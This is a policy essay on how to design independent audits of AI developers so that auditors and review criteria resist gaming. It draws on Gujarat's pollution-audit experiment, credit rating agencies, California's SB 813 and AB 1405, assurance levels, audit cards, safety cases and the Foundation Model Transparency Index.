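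Gujarat's old rules already required auditors to be certified, threatened them with losing certification and limited them to three years per client, but these measures failed. The three-year limit forced a plant to change auditors but let it choose the next one. The threat of losing certification had little effect because the board rarely checked the auditors' work and treated its own review of their reports as a formality. In the inequality above, L was large and d was close to zero.

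The reform left two weaknesses. Plants still knew the dates of the audit visits, so they could run their filters or ease off their boilers that day. Some plants also continued to submit no audit, a problem that better incentives for auditors don't address. In the second year, 70 percent of plants under the new rules submitted an audit, compared with 64 percent under the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

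Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. The main difficulty for AI is the repeat check. Two teams that measure the same chimney with the same instrument can expect similar numbers. AI tests are easier to repeat in one respect, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model, while a plant's emissions vary from day to day. A second team could rerun a fixed test on the stored copy and expose an invented score, but it would find it much harder to prove that the first auditor was wrong to call a company's safeguards "adequate".

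### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies also worked for the companies whose products they judged. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating of AAA, the bank could take its business to a more compliant competitor. Ratings stopped matching the risks, and investors who relied on them lost money.

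Scholl, an independent policy analyst, makes this argument in an opinion piece, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite offer some statistical support. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged bundled debt more accurately than the team that produced ratings for clients. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings diverged more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but both compared judgements of the same debt or the same companies, so the quality of what the agencies rated cannot easily explain the differences.

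Government certification of the agencies did not prevent any of this. Scholl argues that being lax made sense for them, because a strict agency would have lost market share at once, while the penalties for lax ones came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. He also cites the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who more recently paid a fine of only $745,000.

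Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, lost its clients after Enron collapsed. But governments have since avoided destroying another large accounting firm, because so few would be left. The same problem could arise with AI auditors. If only three firms can test a frontier model competently, a regulator will hesitate to ban one, and the firms will know that a ban is unlikely.

In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to collect their fees upfront. A bank could no longer make payment depend on the rating, but it could still choose a different agency the next time. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

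### Private verifiers with a state licence

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a larger role for private reviewers in 2023. The non-profit Fathom promotes a similar plan. As Scholl summarises the idea, the government decides which outcomes count as safe and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check whether developers achieve them. A developer may opt in, in which case one of the IVOs must certify it, and it gets partial protection from lawsuits. An IVO whose clients fail to meet the government's standards can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private body impose penalties on developers, which Fathom's version leaves out. (Clark works for a company that such a system would regulate.)

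Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argued that IVOs could "insulate the facts" about safety from the political decision of what to require. Defenders also argue that competition should encourage IVOs to invent better tests, while a single government agency might be slow to do so.

Scholl objects that developers would choose whichever IVO met the government's minimum most quickly and cheaply, and customers might not push back. A building's buyer wants a strict fire inspection because they would suffer in a fire, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who never bought it. A customer may therefore see a lenient IVO as a sign that the developer is concentrating on useful features.

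The defenders answer that an IVO competing on leniency should lose its licence when its clients cause harm. This could work for frequent harms, such as fraud or biased decisions, because a regulator could compare the clients of different IVOs. It works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a strict IVO holds each client's chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 per year, and a lax one lets it rise to 1 in 100. If the lax IVO has five clients for two years, there is still a 90 percent chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of them causes a catastrophe, and its record will look as good as the strict IVO's. The government would have to judge IVOs by earlier evidence, such as minor incidents or repeat tests. These are also proxies, though an IVO cannot influence all of them as easily as its own reports.

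### What the new American laws require

California adopted parts of this plan in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to the State Assembly's committee analysis. The analysis calls IVOs "super-auditors" that could judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it.

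From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must be registered under AB 1405, according to Mondaq's legal summary. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. IVO status under SB 813 is voluntary, and an auditor gets it by showing the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

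| Measure | Must developers have an audit? | Who chooses and pays? | Independence | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | No | The developer | No interest likely to impair objectivity, no review of the auditor's own earlier work, 12-month cooling-off period | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| SB 813 | No | The developer | Yearly report on methods, governance and relevant funding | Suspension or loss of IVO status; courts may consider the audit |
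| White House accord | Only as a voluntary commitment | Not specified | Not defined | None in law |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Yes, for developers of the most advanced models | The state would consider assigning auditors | A condition of the auditor's licence | Loss of the licence |

AB 1405's independence rules address particular conflicts of interest but still let the audited company hire and pay its auditor. An auditor may not take part if a financial interest "would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity". Read literally, this could cover the hope of being hired again, but that would rule out almost every paid auditor, so officials will presumably read it more narrowly. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically count as meeting some of the requirements.

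California's system could also blur the line between auditing and advice. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes IVOs as reviewing systems and recommending ways to reduce the risks they find. An IVO that returns a year later to check the changes it recommended comes close to reviewing its own work, which AB 1405 forbids.

The legal benefit of an audit is modest and uncertain. If someone sues a company over harm caused by an AI model, SB 813 makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq expects that courts may count it in the company's favour. This is much weaker than the protection from lawsuits in the original plan, but it still makes a favourable report worth buying. An unfavourable report could help the other side, particularly if the company did not fix the faults. A company that can choose its auditor and whether to be audited will therefore tend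 to buy an audit when it expects a good result. As a safeguard, AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports for at least ten years, and a court could presumably order them to hand over unfavourable ones.

SB 813 also directs the agency to accept earlier audits that satisfied substantially similar requirements, after an analysis of what they left out. This avoids paying twice for the same work, but a report from an auditor the company chose under looser rules may then support a claim under the stricter ones, so it matters a great deal how thorough that analysis is.

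Illinois requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, so they cannot opt out or wait for a favourable moment. The requirement alone does not stop them from shopping for an auditor, and it makes the largest developers more valuable clients for auditors to keep.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes. The group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

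The White House accord of September 2026 is the least specific. It calls for developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess those controls, while an independent committee of the company's board oversees the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both comply with audits of very different quality.

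Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from a rule that required accreditation. She could still be right about the gap, but her proposed remedies (minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality checks) would leave the developer free to choose and pay the auditor.

### California's November recommendations

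Newsom's order also convened four outside experts, including Hadfield, to advise on stronger rules. The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report in November 2026. It proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

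California's proposal would require independent verification organisations (IVOs) to hold a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or technical skill. CalMatters reports that, under the proposal, the state should also "consider" assigning evaluations to auditors itself instead of letting AI companies hire them. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests, assess models continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, citing Anadolu Agency). None of this is binding, and most of it would need new legislation.

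The proposal would send unredacted findings to the state, so a developer could not keep a finding from the regulator, even if the public never saw it. That differs from arrangements like METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave OpenAI a veto over the published report.

Licensing changes less than it appears to, because Gujarat's board could also strike off dishonest auditors, yet auditors there reported false figures for years. The recommendation that the state assign auditors is much closer to what worked in the experiment, but it is more tentative than the one on licensing. Hadfield was one of the advisers, which suggests that licensed private verifiers and state assignment are compatible, though she may not have agreed with every recommendation.

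### Random assignment and pooled money

Scholl argues that random assignment can't rescue the IVO model, because IVOs that don't compete for clients lose the incentive to develop better tests, which was the reason for having several of them. Paying more for accuracy, as Gujarat did, might get around this. Auditors there had no say in which plants they got under the new rules, but in the second year the most accurate earned 50% more than the least accurate. A state could similarly pay AI auditors more, or give them more work, when later checks confirm their findings, so that they compete on accuracy instead of leniency.

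Rewarding auditors for accuracy requires a measure of accuracy, which auditors could game. An auditor rewarded for results that a second team can reproduce may concentrate on fixed tests and neglect open-ended investigation, even though that may be how the most serious problems are found. The state could reduce this risk by also rewarding auditors who discover a serious fault that others missed.

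Random assignment also has to be binding. If a developer in a voluntary system can withdraw when it draws a strict auditor and then apply again, it can keep trying until it draws a lenient one. Random assignment is also weaker in a small market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. With only four AI auditors, each would meet the same developers again within a few years, and a developer could offer a lenient auditor consulting work between audits. The state would have to ban such work for a period before and after each audit.

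Pooled funding replaces individual fees with a common fund. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into one, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A fund removes the direct payment from developer to auditor, but if developers still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Contributions should also be compulsory, or a large contributor could threaten to leave. In Gujarat, researchers assigned the auditors and a central fund paid them, and nobody knows whether either measure would have worked alone.

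California's report assumes that companies will keep paying for audits, since it proposes a surcharge on audit fees to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. If developers still choose their auditors, the surcharge would make cheap audits slightly more attractive, because a developer that spends less on auditing would also pay a smaller surcharge.

### Contracts, cooling-off periods and embedded evaluators

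A company can also influence an audit through the contract. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, finds nothing wrong within it and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. A standard contract written by the regulator could fix the scope, the minimum access and the time allowed. It could also require payment in advance, prevent the developer from editing the findings, and require whichever side ends the audit early to report this to the regulator. More than 200 researchers and evaluators asked for some of these terms in a September 2026 letter. They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, and companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff.

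Such contracts would not stop a developer from picking the most lenient auditor. But a regulator could introduce them quickly, even while developers still choose their auditors, and they would make audits easier to compare. The rule about ending an audit early would also expose some shopping for lenient auditors, because the regulator would learn which auditors a developer had hired and dropped, though not which ones it had approached but never hired.

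Cooling-off periods address the narrower problem of people judging their own recent work. AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the previous 12 months. As Mondaq describes it, the rule applies to people who move from the developer to the auditor. The opposite move may be the greater temptation, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a leading laboratory has a reason to stay friendly with it, whoever pays for the audit.

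Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or longer instead of visiting for a few days. In his order, Newsom asked the experts whether California should place IVO staff at frontier companies this way. Embedding gives evaluators time and lets them see decisions as people make them, which makes it harder for a company to prepare a special model or a tidy set of records for the audit. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI is an early test.

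Embedded evaluators may come to see things as their hosts do. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results show that incentives can overcome a good deal of bias, but auditors there spent only about three days a year at each plant. Nobody has tested whether the same incentives would work on someone who shares an office with the people under review. A regulator could limit the risk by paying embedded evaluators itself, rotating them between companies and having a separate team repeat part of their work.

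### Who checks the auditors?

After the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a private non-profit corporation to oversee the auditors of public companies. It decides who may perform these audits, investigates them and sets fines. Three former heads of the country's securities regulator wanted Congress to also make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the corporation works by making bad audits more likely to be caught and the penalties heavier.

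California's agency could do something similar for AI, since AB 1405 lets it investigate violations and remove auditors from the register. But it would learn little if it waited for complaints, as New York City did when enforcing its hiring law. The auditor and the client are best placed to notice a lenient audit, and neither has a reason to complain. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. This would help the agency find weak audits, provided it can see confidential tests.

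Repeat checks would be more reliable, and the extra work is manageable. If a proper evaluation takes 20 working days and the agency repeats one in five evaluations at random, the repeats add an average of four working days per audit. The team that does the repeat check needs the same access to the model as the first auditor, and it must not depend on the developer for its next job. In Gujarat, the plants in the study could never hire the engineering colleges that repeated the readings, because the colleges were certified for a different class of plant.

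## Can review criteria be written so that meeting them requires real safety?

A badly worded criterion can undermine even an independent audit. Suppose a rule requires a developer to have a written plan for dealing with misuse of its model. Auditors will agree on whether the developer complies, but it can comply by writing a plan and filing it. If the rule instead requires the developer to deal with misuse responsibly, a document is no longer enough. But auditors can disagree about what "responsibly" means, so the developer can shop for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and they want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

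Some criteria are specific but can't be met with a written plan alone. For example, a regulator could require a developer's staff to cut off a misused account within an hour in an unannounced drill. The developer could still rehearse that drill and neglect the kinds of misuse it leaves out, so better wording makes gaming harder but does not end it.

### Certifying the company or testing the product

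ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company that wants a certificate must set policies, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, make people responsible for them, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An outside body then checks that it does so. The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum refusal rate for any model.

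A product test shows how one version of a model behaved under certain conditions. If the model refuses 96 percent of dangerous requests, a buyer learns something about that version, but not whether the company would notice if the next one refused only 60 percent. A company certified for its risk procedures, on the other hand, could knowingly sell the 60 percent model if it had assessed, recorded and accepted the risk under those procedures.

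Company reviews and product tests can be gamed in different ways. A company can improve its records more easily than its decisions, and it can seek a certificate that covers only its best-run department. Developers can game a product test with any of the methods they use to raise benchmark scores. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its software, computing hardware and decision-making. They point out that a model can do harm inside the company even if the public never gets to use it.

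### Averages, minimums and what they hide

Manheim's strategies for designing metrics that are harder to game include several steps to take before anyone picks a number. The designers agree on a coherent goal, work out what causes it, imagine how people would game each proposed measure (which Manheim calls "pre-gaming"), and set dates for checking how people actually behave. Manheim also warns against answering every trick with another detailed instruction. For example, a school that measures teachers' classroom hours will discourage them from preparing lessons. If it then also prescribes preparation hours, good teachers lose the freedom to spend their time where it helps most.

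He next suggests using several different measures. They usually call for different behaviour, so a developer that games one may do worse on another. For example, a model that refuses almost everything will do well on dangerous requests and badly on harmless ones. Extra measures also protect qualities that would otherwise be ignored. If a school's rating depends only on reading and arithmetic, science and art count for nothing, so even a crude measure of them is an improvement. However, the added complexity may leave participants unsure what to aim for, and designers will find it harder to predict how people will game the whole set.

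A reviewer then has to combine the measures. Suppose a review weights reliability in ordinary tasks at 50 percent, protection of private data at 30 percent and refusal of dangerous requests at 20 percent. To pass a model, one rule might require a weighted average of at least 80, while another might require at least 75 on every measure.

| | Reliability | Privacy | Refusal | Weighted average | Average of at least 80? | Every score at least 75? |
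|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 90 | 40 | 84.0 | Pass | Fail |
| Model B | 78 | 80 | 79 | 78.8 | Fail | Pass |

Model A refuses only 40 percent of dangerous requests, but it passes on the average because it is so reliable at everything else. Model B has no serious weakness and fails. More generally, if a quality has weight w and the pass mark is T, a model with perfect scores on everything else can pass with a score as low as

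s = (T − 100 · (1 − w)) / w.

Refusal counts for 20% of the total score and the pass mark is 80 out of 100, so a model with full marks on everything else could help with every dangerous request and still pass. Requiring a minimum score on each criterion prevents this, because high reliability can't make up for a failing score on refusal. Ulurmak and Kurban want capability, safety and the company's disclosures reported separately, so that good paperwork can't offset a model that is easy to misuse.

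Minimum scores can still hide weaknesses, because each score is usually an average itself. A model could score 75 on refusals by refusing every request in three of four equally large categories of danger and none in the fourth. The regulator could set a minimum for each category, but extra minimums, like extra audits, fail more good systems by bad luck. A system with a 95 percent chance of passing each of ten independent minimums has a 60 percent chance of passing them all. Allowing retries would help good systems pass, but it would also give weak systems more chances.

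A minimum also gives developers no reason to go beyond it. Manheim sees this as an advantage because people who need only reach a set figure have less reason to distort their work than people who must maximise it. But he also cites limits on airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to measure duty hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, and crews may now be more overworked than before. Similarly, a developer whose earlier models refused 90 percent of dangerous requests might settle for 76 percent once it knew that 75 was enough.

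### Settling some criteria after the work is done

A reviewer can also leave part of the metric undecided until the developer has finished. The developer then cannot aim at that part, and the reviewer can respond to any gaming discovered by then. Manheim warns that people who choose a whole metric afterwards often end up justifying a decision they have already made. He would therefore leave only some details undecided, such as the weights on different measures or whether to drop a measure that proves unreliable.

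Suppose a review includes a public test and a fresh test of the same skill and difficulty. The reviewer announces that it will discard the public test result for any model that scores more than 10 points higher on that test than on the fresh one, though nobody knows in advance which results will count. A developer that trains on the public questions can then gain at most 10 points over its fresh score. Some incentive to train on them remains, because a gap of 9 points would still pass.

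Changing the weights afterwards is riskier, because it can raise or lower a model's score when the model has not changed, as happened on the clinical benchmark in the simulation by Dave and colleagues. For example, a hypothetical model that rates 80 for reasoning and 50 for medical knowledge would score 60.5 on a medical benchmark that gives knowledge 65 percent of the weight and reasoning 35 percent. With equal weights it would score 65, although its medical knowledge has not improved.

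Dave and colleagues ran a 40-round simulation with six AI companies, six kinds of capability and 51 groups of customers. The companies shifted their work towards whatever the set of benchmarks as a whole rewarded, so the choice of benchmarks affected how far each score could be trusted. When the opening set included a test of specialist knowledge, the private versions of the clinical and legal benchmarks never became more misleading, at least in the runs where fixed rules governed the companies. A benchmark for following instructions became more misleading whichever set was used. The researchers conclude that no set of benchmarks is neutral.

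The simulation's detailed results depend on benchmark weights and customer needs that the researchers chose themselves. When they counted only customers who cared a great deal about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening the gap. A regulator therefore can't use the simulation to decide which tests to combine, but it does give a reason to reconsider the old tests whenever someone adds a new one.

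Deciding the criteria late also delays feedback and looks unfair, especially if an official who has seen the results can discard the one measure that a favoured company failed. Manheim suggests a transparent procedure run by someone not directly involved in the review. A random draw arranged beforehand would remove that person's discretion too.

He also recommends adding human judges, who can notice sloppy work that a simple count would reward, though this tempts people to curry favour with them. He argues that it is sometimes better not to measure at all. If no available test can tell whether a model will deceive its users, a certificate that openly leaves out deception may mislead buyers less than one that includes an unreliable score.

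### How much confidence an audit justifies

Brundage and colleagues try to avoid choosing between rigid and loose rules by standardising the process and the report while leaving the methods to the auditor. Auditors would define their own metrics and criteria instead of checking the ones the company had selected, and they could widen the scope if they found something suspicious. A developer would find it harder to prepare for an unfamiliar method, but it could still study the auditor's earlier reports or influence where the auditor looks by offering certain documents and staff first.

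Audits are harder to compare when auditors can choose their own methods. Brundage and colleagues also want procedures to be automated, transparent and reproducible where possible, which would make comparison easier. But a developer can rehearse a procedure that anyone can reproduce, so auditors will have to keep part of their work unpredictable.

To show readers how far they can rely on an audit, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

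| Level | What the auditors rely on and can establish | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about particular systems | Yes. It matches the best current practice and is the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
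| AAL-3 | They take fewer assumptions on trust and examine the company's systems and processes more fully | No |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

The levels describe confidence in an audit's findings, not the safety of the company. An AAL-2 audit could establish quite firmly that a developer's safeguards are poor, and the developer might still advertise "AAL-2" as if it were a safety grade. A developer might also seek a high level for a claim that is easy to prove, such as that it deletes customers' data after 30 days.

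Brundage and colleagues make such narrow audits harder by specifying what auditors should cover, including deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security, and social effects such as addiction. Auditors would compare the company's practices with the law, the best practice in the industry, and the company's own policies. The company's own policies are the weakest standard because the company can weaken them.

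At AAL-1, the easiest thing for a dishonest developer to improve is the information it gives the auditor. Only AAL-4 would rule that out, but developers could not comply with a law that required it today because nobody can yet provide that level of assurance.

### Plans registered in advance

An auditor who is free to choose methods can choose, even unintentionally, the analysis that gives the most convenient answer. Researchers guard against this with pre-registration, which means filing a dated plan before they see the results. An AI auditor could file a plan with the regulator, and the regulator could keep it from the developer until the audit was over. The plan could still leave some weights open, as Manheim suggests, if it specified who would set them and how.

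Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tested whether audits of benchmarks can be trusted. They planned to have human reviewers check that their main measure captured the quality it was supposed to, but later dropped the check. Their plan had specified what to do in that case, so they withdrew the claim that the measure captured this quality and changed its name from "Construct Sensitivity Ratio" to "Contrast Selectivity Ratio". Without the plan, readers might never have known that the stronger claim had depended on a check that was never done.

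An audit of this kind alters a benchmark's questions and watches the scores. Changes to the layout or wording should make little difference. On many benchmarks, a change to the very thing under test should make a large one. The measure is

R = A / max(L, W, 0.01),

where A is the average change in score after altering the thing under test, and L and W are the average changes after altering the layout and the wording. A high R seems to show that the benchmark reacts to the right things.

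On a benchmark for recognising hate speech, a fault in the scoring software made L and W exactly zero, while A was 0.2. The formula would then give R = 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, an excellent result caused entirely by the fault. Li and colleagues had introduced the fault while fixing another one, and they found it only by inspecting the probabilities behind the scores. On a separate test for social stereotypes, a model from the French company Mistral nearly always preferred the stereotyped sentence in each pair. The software had marked those sentences as the correct answers, so the model scored 0.99, which looked like near-perfect fairness.

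The study covered two small open models on five safety benchmarks, with 200 questions from each. Li and colleagues set six conditions for treating a result as confirmed, and none of the ten combinations of model and benchmark met them all. None could have, because two of the conditions were not yet fully implemented, so this result is not evidence against the benchmarks. Three combinations did not suit the method, three relied on scoring that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical check, and two passed every check then in use. The study can show that an audit may go badly wrong without any sign in the published numbers, but it covers too few cases to show how often this happens.

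Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a history of their errors, including the original wrong numbers. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), an audit of tests for models that handle both images and text, checks itself against the same five kinds of failure. It reports one serious bug, in which the software copied correct answers into the models' responses. This cut the number of "unanimous conflicts" (presumably questions on which every model disagreed with the answer key) from 134 to 12 and made the benchmarks look much cleaner than they were.

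A developer could still run private trial audits first and register only the audits it expects to pass. It could also press for a vague plan that permits almost any analysis. A regulator could reject plans that don't define the pass mark or the main measure, but it would struggle to detect the private trials.

### What a complete report leaves out

An audit can follow its plan faithfully and still be weak, so readers need enough information to judge it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record of that information. An audit card states who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also gives the auditors' assumptions, the reasons for their choices and the limits of their findings.

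Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside groups, giving each item 0, 1 or 2. The average was 1.25 for describing what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. Seventeen of the 20 reports contained nothing on selection or payment, although evidence from Gujarat's pollution audits suggests this is among the most important things to know about an auditor.

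The scores measure how fully a report describes an audit, not how good the audit was. A report gets full marks for the item on review even if it states that nobody reviewed the work, as long as it justifies this. That is reasonable for a document meant to inform readers, who can then discount the findings. But the scores would make a poor pass mark, because a developer could comply by writing a good explanation for each missing safeguard.

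A safety case requires more of the developer. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might claim that its model will not give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. It would break this into smaller claims, such as that a filter blocks dangerous requests and that staff detect any user who gets past it, and give evidence for each. The regulator decides what the developer must show but lets it choose its safeguards, so a new kind of safeguard does not require a new rule.

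The developer can still improve the safety argument without improving the system, and assumptions are the easiest part to change. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 1 in 100 dangerous requests. If they fail independently, 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. If they fail on the same requests, such as those in a language that neither handles well, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100. The developer can therefore make the system look up to 100 times safer by assuming independence.

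A safety case can fail if it starts from the assumption that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious design faults, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, given its long record. To guard against this, an AI regulator could pay a separate team to argue that a system is unsafe, and require the developer to answer that argument before release.

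### Did companies become more open when the criteria changed?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a rare chance to see what happens when reviewers revise their criteria. It scores AI companies on what they disclose about their main model, from the source of its training data to the rules for its use, giving one point for each of 100 indicators they meet. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), announced that later editions would adjust the indicators as AI and AI policy changed. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report the results of all three editions in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

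| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Indicators | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The original 100 | The index team searched public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The same 100 | All 14 companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Seven companies submitted reports; the team researched six |

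Much of the rise in 2024 was real, since the indicators stayed the same and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of them. But some points were nearly worthless. A company could earn one by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". In 2025 the team asked instead for a list of the capabilities the company had specifically trained the model for. It also stopped accepting an evaluation as reproducible unless the company released the code and prompts.

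Harder indicators probably explain part of the 17-point fall in 2025, but the team also made some indicators easier. Companies now had to name only their five largest sources of each kind of training data, and could usually earn a point by explaining that another party held the information or that a contract kept it secret. The set of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI entering for the first time, and xAI got just 14 points.

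Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years, so neither new entrants nor missing reports can explain their lower scores. They lost 2, 6, 29 and 14 points respectively, or about 13 on average. Harder indicators alone would probably have produced more similar losses, though a new indicator can suit one company better than another. The evidence of reduced disclosure is more direct for AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that in 2024 published the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model but in 2025 did not.

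Readers cannot tell from the averages alone how much of the fall came from secrecy. When statisticians change the basket of goods in a price index, they often calculate the index for one period with both the old basket and the new. The index team could likewise score one year's disclosures against both the old and new indicators. Comparing scores on the nine unchanged indicators would also be fair, but it would cover less than a tenth of the index.

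Revising the criteria may have left less room for interpretation. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time in 2025, up from 85.3 percent the year before. Clearer wording could explain the increase, but scorers also agree easily when a company discloses nothing. Wan and colleagues then let the companies respond, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. Companies that published something new to earn a point were not gaming the index, because it measures disclosure.

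The total score still hides weaknesses, as a weighted average does. Anthropic earned every point for its acceptable use policy and none for the computation used in training or the properties of its training data. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. One would expect them to treat a minimum requirement the same way.

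Even a perfect score would show only that a company is open, because a company could earn many of the points by accurately describing poor safeguards. Companies are also least likely to disclose what would help most in judging other test results. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only four published evaluations of its risks when they released it. An indicator added in 2025 gives a point for disclosing how much the training data overlapped with the tests of the model's capabilities. Readers need this information to judge whether contamination has inflated a score, but no company earned the point.
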